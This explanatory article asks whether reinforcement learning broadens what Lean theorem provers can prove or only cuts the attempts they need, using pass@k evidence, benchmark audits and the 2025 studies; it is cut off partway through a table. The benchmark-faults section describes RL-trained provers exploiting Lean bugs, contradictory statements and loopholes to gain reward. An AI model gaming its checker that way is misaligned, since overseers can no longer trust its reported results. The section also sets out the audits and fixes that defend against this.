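# Does reinforcement learning let Lean provers prove more theorems, or only prove them in fewer attempts? The pass@k evidence

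## Lean provers, how they are trained, and the question

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every inference. A Lean prover is a language model that takes a theorem written in Lean and generates a proof attempt, which Lean then accepts or rejects.

Developers train these models in stages, often ending with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for each of its own attempts that Lean accepts. After RL, a prover typically succeeds more often on its first try. It is less clear whether RL lets it prove theorems that the earlier model could not, or only reduces the number of attempts it needs. For ordinary mathematics questions and programming tasks, several studies in 2025 found that RL only reduced the number of attempts. Lean is a good setting for testing this again because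 it checks proofs exactly.

### What it means for Lean to accept a proof

Lean represents a proof as a *proof term*, an expression in its logical language that spells out the whole argument. People usually build long terms with *tactics*, which Lean's official tutorial describes as instructions for constructing the term, and work on one goal at a time.

Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, makes a short example. It asks for a proof that every composite number can take the form xy + yz + zx + 1, with x, y and z positive integers. A composite number is a product of two integers m and n, each at least 2, so the problem and a proof can look like this:

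```lean
theorem composite_form (m n : ℤ) (hm : 2 ≤ m) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      x * y + y * z + z * x + 1 = m * n := by
  refine ⟨m - 1, n - 1, 1, ?_, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · linarith
  · linarith
  · linarith
  · ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, in which `hm` and `hn` name the two assumptions. The rest is the proof. The `refine` line proposes m − 1, n − 1 and 1 as the values of x, y and z, and leaves four goals, one for each `?_`. Three are to show that the values are positive, and the fourth is to show that the equation holds. Lean's record of an open goal is called its *proof state*. For the first goal, it lists the assumptions 2 ≤ m and 2 ≤ n and the claim still to prove, 0 < m − 1. The tactic `linarith` closes that goal by linear arithmetic, and `ring` closes the equation by multiplying out. The proof is adapted from one by OpenAI's GPT-4o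 on the *PutnamBench* project page. The project's maintainers count the problem among the easiest in the contest's history and note that the proof depends entirely on the choice of the three values. A model that proposes other values will usually get stuck, even if it uses the tactics correctly.

Once the tactics have run, a small program inside Lean, the *kernel*, checks the resulting term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on Lean's internals, defines the kernel as a program with only what is needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress that the tactics don't need to be trusted, because the kernel checks what they produce before Lean accepts a proof. The kernel will therefore reject a wrong proof even if a language model chose the tactics blindly.

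According to Lean's reference manual, an accepted proof shows that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This leaves two gaps, which also affect any training reward based on Lean's check. First, Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and treats it as an extra axiom, so anyone who scores a prover has to throw out proofs that rely on it. Second, even when a proof is valid, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) first counted eight solved problems on a competition benchmark, but after talking with the benchmark's makers they dropped one whose formal version misstated the problem.

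### Whole proofs and tree search

In *whole-proof generation*, the model reads the theorem and writes a complete proof, which Lean checks once. In *step-by-step proving*, the model suggests a single tactic, Lean runs it and returns the new proof state, and the model suggests the next tactic. Several tactics may look promising at a given state, so a search program usually keeps a tree of partial proofs and chooses which branch to extend.

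*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. Generating a whole proof at once requires less communication between the model and Lean than generating it tactic by tactic. But the model has to predict the proof state after each tactic, and one wrong prediction can make the rest of the proof fail. DeepSeek's prover can also combine the methods. When Lean reports an error, the system cuts the proof off there, adds the current proof state as a comment, and has the model continue from that point or an earlier one, chosen by a tree search.

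Comparing two models by number of attempts is much simpler when they generate whole proofs, because each attempt is one complete proof. Tree searches have no such unit. Jiang and colleagues list a 2024 result with a budget of 256 passes times 32 states times 600 expansions, and warn that such budgets generally do not convert into a number of attempts.

### From pretraining to reward

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is a convenient specimen of the training, since its makers released the model as it stood after each of the main stages.

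In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code. Xin and colleagues took a model already trained on a lot of mathematics and continued pretraining it on more code and mathematical text, concentrating on Lean and two other proof languages, Isabelle and Metamath. The result is a *base model*, which has seen plenty of Lean but has not yet been trained to prove theorems on request.

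*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on theorems paired with proofs, so that it learns to reproduce the proofs. Human-written Lean proofs are scarce, so developers rely heavily on machine-made ones. Xin and colleagues assembled about 9.6 million training sequences. Their theorems came from Lean's mathematical library Mathlib, an earlier synthetic collection, and Lean Workbook, a set of about 140,000 statements translated automatically from informal problems, mostly from an online forum.

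The machine-made proofs come largely from *expert iteration*, a loop of sampling proofs, checking them, and training on the ones that pass. Lin and colleagues used it to train Goedel-Prover, drawing on a pool that grew to 1.78 million formal statements. They sampled 16 proofs per statement from an existing prover, checked them in Lean, and kept one accepted proof, picked at random, for each statement that had any. They fine-tuned a base model on these proofs, sampled again with the new model, added the newly accepted proofs to the training set, and fine-tuned the original base model again. After eight rounds they had proofs for more than 800,000 statements.

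The label "supervised" can mislead, because these provers also learn from a form of reward. Only proofs that Lean accepts enter the training set, which amounts to a reward of one for an accepted proof and zero for a rejected one. DeepSeek's supervised model learned this way, through expert iteration. Goedel-Prover's supervised version also got its first round of proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which had itself been trained with RL. Lin and colleagues describe their result as SFT without RL, which is correct by the field's conventions. Comparing a supervised prover with its RL-trained successor therefore measures what a further, more direct round of reward training adds, rather than the difference between reward and pure imitation of human proofs.

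In the RL stage the model trains on its own fresh attempts. Each attempt y on a theorem gets a reward r of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not, with no credit for a proof that almost works. Xin and colleagues turned these rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, call the de facto standard for improving reasoning in language models. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and gives each an *advantage* A, its reward r minus the group's mean reward μ, divided by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

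$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much one update can raise the probability of any one attempt, and a penalty (the KL term) applies when the model moves away from its starting version, which makes large changes less likely.

Xin and colleagues used groups of 32. If Lean accepts 16 of the 32 attempts, the mean reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the advantages are near +1 for successes and −1 for failures. If Lean accepts only one attempt, the mean falls to 1/32, and the success gets an advantage of about 5.5 while each failure gets about −0.18. A rare success therefore has a large weight in training, but only if it appears among the sampled attempts.

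If Lean accepts none of the 32 attempts, every reward and their mean are 0, so the formula for each advantage gives 0/0, which in practice is treated as zero. Apart from the KL penalty there is no gradient, so the 32 failures do not change the model. The same happens when all 32 succeed. For a theorem that the model proves once in a thousand attempts, the chance that all 32 fail is 0.999³², or about 97%. Xin and colleagues chose their RL theorems with this in mind, keeping about 4,500 on which the supervised model already had a moderate success rate.

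This arithmetic gives a reason to suspect that RL mostly raises a model's success rate on theorems it can already prove, since all of the direct signal comes from theorems the model sometimes proves. It doesn't settle the question, because the same parameters serve every theorem. What the model learns from one theorem can raise its chances on another it has never proved, and a later group for that other theorem may contain a first success. The same is true of expert iteration, which also learns nothing from a statement without an accepted proof and, unlike GRPO, learns nothing from failed attempts at the theorems it does prove.

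### Counting attempts, and the two benchmarks

The usual measure of a prover is *pass@k*: the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a single theorem that the model proves with probability p per attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a prover has a probability p of 1% of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in a hundred attempts 63% of the time, and at least once in five hundred more than 99% of the time. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average, over its theorems, of the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and each theorem has its own p.

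Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. miniF2F has 488 formal statements from school exercises and from competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, with an emphasis on algebra and number theory. Half are for validation, and developers may train on these, as Xin and colleagues did. The other 244 are the test set. Each test problem accounts for about 0.4 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models is a difference of two or three problems.

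*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a harder benchmark of 640 hand-formalized problems from the undergraduate Putnam Competition, and its Lean version has since grown to 672. The median score in the competition is typically zero out of 120. No formal proofs of the problems existed when the benchmark appeared, so a model could not have memorized one from its pretraining text. About 60% of the problems originally required contestants to find an answer before proving it correct, and testers can either supply that answer or withhold it.

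In 2026 the best systems solve all or nearly all of miniF2F. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Goedel-Architect* that their system solved 242 of the 244 test problems using a single, repeatedly revised proof plan for each, and the last two with guidance from natural-language proofs. Mistral AI reports 100% for *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) but doesn't give the attempt budget. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* is claimed to solve all 672 problems in PutnamBench. These systems revise their proofs over many rounds of feedback from Lean, so it is hard to isolate the effect of RL from their scores. Smaller provers that write whole proofs and still fail on a good part of miniF2F allow more useful comparisons.

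### Sharpening or expansion

The *sharpening* hypothesis is that RL makes a model more likely to produce correct proofs it could already find, but doesn't enable it to prove new theorems. For example, if the starting model proves a theorem in 1% of attempts and the RL-trained model proves it in 20%, RL has made success on the first try twenty times as likely. With five hundred attempts, both models will almost certainly find a proof, so the difference between them almost disappears.

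On the *expansion* hypothesis, RL also yields proofs of theorems that the starting model does not prove within any tested budget. The definition has to mention the budget because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so sampling cannot show that the model would never produce a given proof. Both hypotheses can be true of one model, on different theorems. RL can even reduce the range of theorems a model proves, if it favours a few kinds of proof so strongly that the model stops producing rarer ones.

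The answer bears on whether a capable prover needs reward training at all. If reinforcement learning only reduces the number of attempts needed, a prover trained just to predict the text of proofs, with Lean filtering its output, could replace a reward-trained one by making more attempts. If reinforcement learning lets provers prove more theorems, the prover without it would still miss some of them, even with as many attempts as its users could practically run.

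Published claims conflict, even for nearly the same model. Xin et al. reported that their RL stage produced a "genuine enhancement of fundamental capabilities" that held as the number of attempts grew. He et al. trained the supervised version of the same prover with GRPO on their own data. The resulting model proved more theorems than the supervised version when given few attempts, but fewer when given many.

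## What a pass@k curve can and cannot show

Xin et al. and He et al. give conflicting accounts, both based on pass@k curves, which plot a model's score against the number of attempts, k. These curves are estimates, because nobody knows a model's true probability of proving a given theorem. They also average over theorems, so they can hide which ones a model has gained or lost the ability to prove.

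### Estimating the score

The simplest way to measure pass@100 is to sample 100 proofs of each theorem and count the theorems with at least one success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this count can have high variance. For example, if a theorem's true pass@100 is 0.63, a single run of 100 samples gives either 0 or 1 for that theorem.

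Their remedy is to draw a larger number of samples n, count the c successes among them, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples, out of the n, that contain no success. The formula thus averages over every group of k attempts that could be drawn from the data. If 2 of 200 samples succeed, a group of 100 misses both with probability (100/200) × (99/199), or about 0.249, so the estimate of pass@100 is about 0.751.

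This estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions is the true pass@k. Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, which here gives 0.634, produces a biased estimate. That estimate is too low on average because overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses the estimator to train models, includes a proof that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k. When n equals k, the formula reduces to the plain count from a single run. The last point on a published curve often uses all the samples, so it gets no benefit from averaging. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by a different method, diffusion, recommends drawing at least two to four times as many samples as the largest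 k.

The formula also assumes independent attempts from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses in discussing code-writing systems. A prover that reads Lean's error message before trying again violates that assumption.

### A crossover with two theorems

Suppose a benchmark has two theorems, one easier and one harder. The starting model proves the easier theorem in 10% of attempts and the harder one in 1%. After RL, the model proves the easier theorem in 60% of attempts but never proves the harder one.

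| Attempts k | Starting model, easier theorem | Starting model, harder theorem | Starting model, average | RL-trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

RL has raised the average success rate per attempt more than fivefold. It has also reduced *coverage*, the set of theorems the model proves at least once within a budget, because the model no longer proves the harder theorem. The RL-trained model has the higher pass@k up to 17 attempts. The starting model overtakes it at 18, and this number of attempts is called the *crossover*.

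One can also compare the models by their *attempt ratio*, the number of attempts the starting model needs to match the RL-trained model's score, divided by the number the RL-trained model used. Here the starting model needs 8 attempts to match the RL-trained model's score with one attempt, but only 18 to match its score with ten, so the ratio falls from 8 to 1.8. A claim that RL makes a prover "eight times as efficient" would be true only when the RL-trained model gets one attempt.

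A crossover doesn't show that RL has destroyed an ability. If the RL-trained model still proved the harder theorem once in a thousand attempts, it would score 0.55 at 100 attempts, behind the starting model's 0.82, but by 5,000 attempts both models would score above 0.99. An experiment that stopped at 100 attempts could barely distinguish this case from a complete loss of the ability.

A crossover doesn't rule out expansion either. On a benchmark of 244 theorems, a prover might lose the ability to prove ten theorems after RL but gain the ability to prove four new ones. The curve would show a net loss of six, and only a theorem-by-theorem comparison would reveal the four gains.

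### Failure is always relative to a budget

If a model fails k times in a row on a theorem, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3/k, because a model with that success rate would fail k times in a row only about 5% of the time. A thousand failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. More failed attempts lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

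*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that, with unlimited samples, a model that gives every text some probability would eventually solve every solvable problem. Sampling settings create exceptions. A model builds text from small pieces called tokens, and a common setting, used by Chen and colleagues, for example, discards the least likely tokens at each step. Evaluators also usually cap the length of an attempt. The model cannot produce a proof that needs a discarded token or exceeds the cap, although it might under other settings.

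In a pass@k test, saying that a model "can prove" a theorem means that it proves it within a stated number of attempts. One accepted proof is enough to show that the starting model could already prove a theorem, but no number of failed attempts shows that it couldn't. Any claim that reinforcement learning let a model prove new theorems is therefore provisional, because the starting model may prove them when given more attempts.

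Coverage at large budgets is meaningful because some models fail even with thousands of attempts. Brown and colleagues gave eight models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and none solved any. They suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. A model that finds a proof within a few hundred attempts before reinforcement learning has usually already learned a good deal about how to write one.

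### Why a few hard theorems decide the far end

When k is large, most theorems in a benchmark have little effect on the slope of the pass@k curve. In k attempts, a model almost certainly proves a theorem if its probability of success on each attempt is 10/k. The chance of proving it falls to 63% if that probability is 1/k, and to about 10% if it is 0.1/k. The slope at 1,000 attempts therefore depends mostly on theorems that the model proves about once in a thousand attempts, and there may be only a handful of them.

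Brown and colleagues measured how coverage grows over such a range. They sampled 10,000 attempts per problem from two general-purpose chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on several kinds of task, including 130 theorems from the Lean version of miniF2F's test set. Coverage kept rising on all the tasks, and with enough attempts both models scored higher than GPT-4o, a stronger model, did with one attempt. For most tasks, the formula log(coverage) ≈ ak^b, with constants a and b fitted to the data, described the growth well.

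That regularity is odd because the chance of failing all k attempts at a single problem, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to variation in p across problems. Using the same data for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the failure rate falls exponentially on each problem. The average falls more slowly because the problems that remain unsolved as k increases are the harder ones.

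They also prove when the average follows a power law. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1) for some positive b, then at large k

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \propto k^{-b},$$

and, under mild conditions, the converse holds too. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. With b = 1, ten times as many attempts cut that share to a tenth. With b = 0.3, they only halve it.

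The models before and after RL can therefore differ greatly in typical success rate and still have nearly the same curve at large k, provided the hardest theorems are about equally hard for both. Extending a curve beyond the tested number of attempts also requires guessing the success rates of theorems the model has not yet proved. Schaeffer and colleagues do this by fitting a distribution to the observed success rates and using the number of unsolved problems to estimate its lower tail. But their method depends on an assumed shape for that tail, and the law would fail if the model could never prove some theorems. Caution is also warranted in Lean because Brown and colleagues' formula fitted worst on the miniF2F theorems.

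### What Lean's check settles

In ordinary mathematics, a grader usually looks only at the final answer, which a model may guess. Lean removes this problem by checking the entire proof. Tests for computer programs are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, some solutions listed as correct failed the tests.

Lean also makes pass@k a score that a user could obtain, because its checker picks out any correct proof among the attempts. On ordinary word problems from the MATH dataset, the user still has to pick out the right answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of those problems rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, but the biggest improvement that Brown and colleagues got from automatic selection methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

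Lean checks proofs exactly, but the count of solved theorems can still be inaccurate because the theorem statements may be faulty. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, reviewed all 488 problems in the benchmark and found 16 whose formal statements were unprovable as written. For more than half of the problems, the formal and informal statements disagreed, often because the formal one was easier. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. A prover can score 100% only on a version where any unprovable test statements have been corrected.

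An unprovable statement lowers both models' scores equally, but other faults in a benchmark's statements can change the gap between models. Ospanov and colleagues gave several provers 32 attempts at each statement, which another model had translated into Lean from an informal problem. With the original wording, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL scored 42.2% and a later model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, scored 69.7%. When the problems kept their full competition form, including the need to find the answer, the scores were 40.6% and 55.7%. The gap between the same two models shrank from 27.5 points to 15.1.

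*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five Lean benchmarks and their variants and describes further hazards. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a careless translation can change a problem's meaning without producing an error message. Some statements had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. One required a certain property to fail for every number below N, though it trivially holds for zero. A short proof can use such a contradiction and skip the intended mathematics.

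Faults like this could favour the RL-trained model, since RL rewards whatever Lean accepts. Before version 4.20.0, Lean itself had a bug that let some incomplete proofs pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect RL-trained provers to find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. They recommend using a patched version of Lean, checking the axioms behind each proof, and banning or restricting `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel.

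Software versions also affect whether legitimate proofs pass. Lean and Mathlib change quickly, and a model that learned a lemma's old name will fail when it uses that name under a release that has dropped it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used variants of miniF2F and note that papers often omit which one they used. Evaluators also stop Lean after a fixed time, so whether a proof with a slow tactic passes can depend on the time limit. Comparisons between scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence about RL, even when both papers report pass@32 on "miniF2F".

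### Temperature, prompt and wording

*Temperature* controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the attempts more varied. For a code model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A curve drawn at a single temperature may therefore understate a model's pass rate at either small or large k. If RL has narrowed the range of proofs that a model writes, its best temperature may also differ from that of its starting model.

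Prompts matter most for base models, which have had no training in following instructions. If the prompt only asks for a proof, a base model may write something else, and its failures would then reflect the format of the request. Including a few worked examples in the prompt makes the test fairer.

Even a trained prover's pass rate depends on how it is prompted. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B 32 attempts at each miniF2F test theorem. It proved 64.6% of them when it wrote the proof directly and 75.0% when it reasoned in text first. The reasoning attempts were also nine to ten times as long, so 32 of them took much more computation.

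In their main experiment, they varied the wording of the theorems. They had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 variants of each miniF2F statement, for example by reordering terms, rearranging an equation or renaming variables. They kept variants that came with a Lean proof of equivalence to the original, and removed by hand those that made the problem needlessly complicated or too simple. This left about 5,700 statements. Each prover attempted every variant 64 times at temperature 0.7.

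All the provers did worse on a randomly chosen variant than on the original. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B without the reasoning step, pass@8 fell from 78.4% to 71.1% on the validation half and from 61.7% to 59.7% on the test half. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the larger drop on validation to surface features that the model's developers had, in effect, selected for. This seems plausible because developers openly use that half.

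The effects on some theorems were much larger than the averages. In several cases the model failed all 64 attempts at the original statement, then succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts, or even all 16, at an equivalent one. Lean can convert a proof of the variant into a proof of the original, so the model already had the mathematics it needed. An experimenter who saw only the 64 failures, and then a success after RL, might have reported a new ability when the model had only become less sensitive to notation.

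Rewording can also raise a score without any training. Spreading 64 attempts evenly over eight of the prepared variants raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score on the test half from 66.8% to 68.8%, a gain as large as some that developers credit to RL. Goedel-Prover's supervised version did not improve.

### Noise, and what makes a fair comparison

A two-point gain on miniF2F's test set is only about five theorems. Suppose that at some budget a model is uncertain on 30 of the 244 theorems, with an even chance of proving each, and is certain to prove or certain to fail each of the others. Across repeated runs, its score would fall within about 2.2 points of its average 95% of the time. The difference between two such models' scores would fall within about 3.1 points of its average equally often.

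Luck can also make a theorem look newly proved. Suppose two identical models each have a 1/k chance of proving a theorem on any one attempt. If each gets k attempts, there is about a 23% chance that only the first model proves it, and the same chance that only the second does. A list of theorems that "only the RL-trained model solved" will therefore include some that it solved alone by luck. Giving the starting model fresh attempts at the listed theorems can remove these.

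The numbers of theorems gained and lost are also more informative than the net gain. If a prover gains five theorems after RL and loses none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time. If it gains fifteen and loses ten, the score rises by the same two points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time.

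A *matched pair* is two models that differ only in the RL stage and that evaluators test on equal terms. In practice this requires the following:

- The starting model is the exact version from which RL began, with no extra example proofs or outputs from a stronger model added along the way.
- Neither model has trained on the test theorems.
- Both models face the same statements, with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib, the same time limit and the same rules about axioms.
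- Each model gets a prompt that suits it and a temperature chosen for the budget, preferably on separate theorems. The cap on length is the same for both, and the evaluators report how long the attempts were.
- Both make the same number of independent attempts, well above the largest k on the curve, and that k is large enough to reveal a crossover if one is likely.
- The evaluators publish the number of successes for each theorem, and they retest any theorem that only one model proved.

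## The 2025 finding in mathematics and code

The best-known evidence for sharpening is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at Tsinghua University published in April 2025 and later revised. They compared models before and after RL on ordinary mathematics, programming and problems with images. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored higher. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. Yue and colleagues drew the much stronger conclusion that current RL methods don't take a model beyond the reasoning its base model can already do.

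### The comparison

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Another group had already trained these versions directly from the base models with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer. The benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. Both models in each pair sampled at temperature 0.6 and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

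The base models got no worked examples in their prompts, because examples might have improved their reasoning. Without examples, base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical responses, which lowers their scores at small k. Part of RL's gain on the first try therefore probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. The base models' recovery at large k is also more impressive given this handicap.

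On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The programming and image tests gave similar curves, although the starting models in those tests had already received some fine-tuning.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and held back 821 similar problems for testing. All scores are percentages:

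| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on the held-back problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, but on the held-back problems pass@1 rose only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4 points. This later pattern looks at least partly like overfitting.

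The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six RL algorithms scored between 23.8% and 28.1% at pass@1 on the held-out problems, and between 67.0% and 69.7% at pass@256, where the base model scored 69.1%. Three of the six were still slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts, as were all six on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems. Any crossover in these runs therefore often lay beyond the number of attempts tested.

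### The evidence for a bound

Yue and colleagues checked whether the RL-trained models solved different problems from the models they started from. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 problems and its RL-trained counterpart solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. These samples are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, the four AIME differences would all go in the same direction about 12% of the time.

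They then asked whether the base model would plausibly have written the RL-trained model's solutions. Their measure was *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, and each p is the probability that the model gives to one token, given the problem and the tokens before it. The base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's responses was in the lower part of the range for its own responses. Yue and colleagues inferred that the base model was quite likely to produce such responses.

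The perplexity evidence is weak because it covers only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model per problem. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a rare but essential step. Suppose the base model gives 999 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.99 each, and the token that introduces the key idea a probability of one in a million. The base model would hardly ever produce the idea, but the solution's perplexity would be about 1.02, compared with 1.01 if that token were as predictable as the rest.

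The hand checks are more convincing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On the grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. In this small sample, the base model's rare successes were therefore mostly real solutions.

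Yue and colleagues also tested *distillation*, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's outputs. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly above the base model at every k, so a trained model can beat its base model at large k in this kind of test. This doesn't show that RL is unable to do the same, since the distilled model had a teacher's solutions to copy.

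For a closer comparison, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, trained one base model on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning, which imitated worked solutions, or RL, which rewarded correct answers. On Minerva, the RL-trained model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the supervised model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the supervised model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RL-trained model 55.2%.

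### Does catching up imply a bound?

There is also a theoretical argument that RL can't escape its starting model. Wu and colleagues write the aim of RL with a KL penalty as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here q is the starting model's probability of giving response y to problem x, π is the trained model's probability, and R is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. A larger β means a weaker penalty. The best possible π has a simple form:

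$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto q(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}.$$

Ideal training thus multiplies the odds of success on each problem by e^β. A response with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards, which is the "leash". But hardly any response starts at exactly zero, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so the strict bound excludes very little. If e^β is 1,000, a success rate of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand. A problem that was unsolvable in any realistic number of attempts can then be solved in a few thousand.

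The formula also implies that success becomes more likely on every problem the starting model has any chance of solving, so pass@k would never fall. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must come from differences between real training and this ideal. Real training estimates success from a few samples, and an update for one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. Yue and colleagues also trained without the KL penalty.

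RL could let a model solve problems it almost never solved before just by making familiar steps more reliable. Suppose a solution needs ten correct steps and a model gets each one right a third of the time. It will succeed about once in 59,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will succeed in about 35% of attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain the gains they saw on some puzzles.

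*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a counterexample to the general claim that RL cannot extend what a model can solve. A model that handles images and text solved no mazes with two or more turns in up to 512 attempts. After RL, it succeeded about 10% of the time on mazes with two turns. The task is narrow and artificial, and the starting model could barely do it, so the result is weak evidence of how often RL has this effect in mathematics.

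Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the math problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in ordinary RL, but these gains didn't show in the total because the model became unable to solve a larger number of other problems as training continued. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points.

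Chen, Zheng and colleagues then trained the model only on problems where all eight of its sampled attempts had failed. GRPO gives no training signal in this case because it subtracts the group's mean reward, so they gave each failure a negative reward without subtracting the mean. This pushed the model away from its wrong answers. On the harder benchmarks, its pass@256 rose above the base model's.

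The full method gives most weight to the same kind of problem. At 256 attempts, it scored within half a point of the base model on three benchmarks and ten points higher on AIME 2025, a difference of three problems. A standard RL method scored 3 to 10 points below the base model on the same four benchmarks. This is good evidence that RL doesn't have to reduce coverage, but only modest evidence that RL can increase it.

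### Longer training

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) makes the best-known claim that RL expands a model's abilities if training goes on long enough. The team trained a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO and several measures to keep the model exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference model in the KL penalty.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested its released models and several others problem by problem. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics and up to 2,048 on most other tasks. The table gives the number of problems in each group:

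| RL-trained model | Both solved | Only the RL-trained model solved | Only the starting model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
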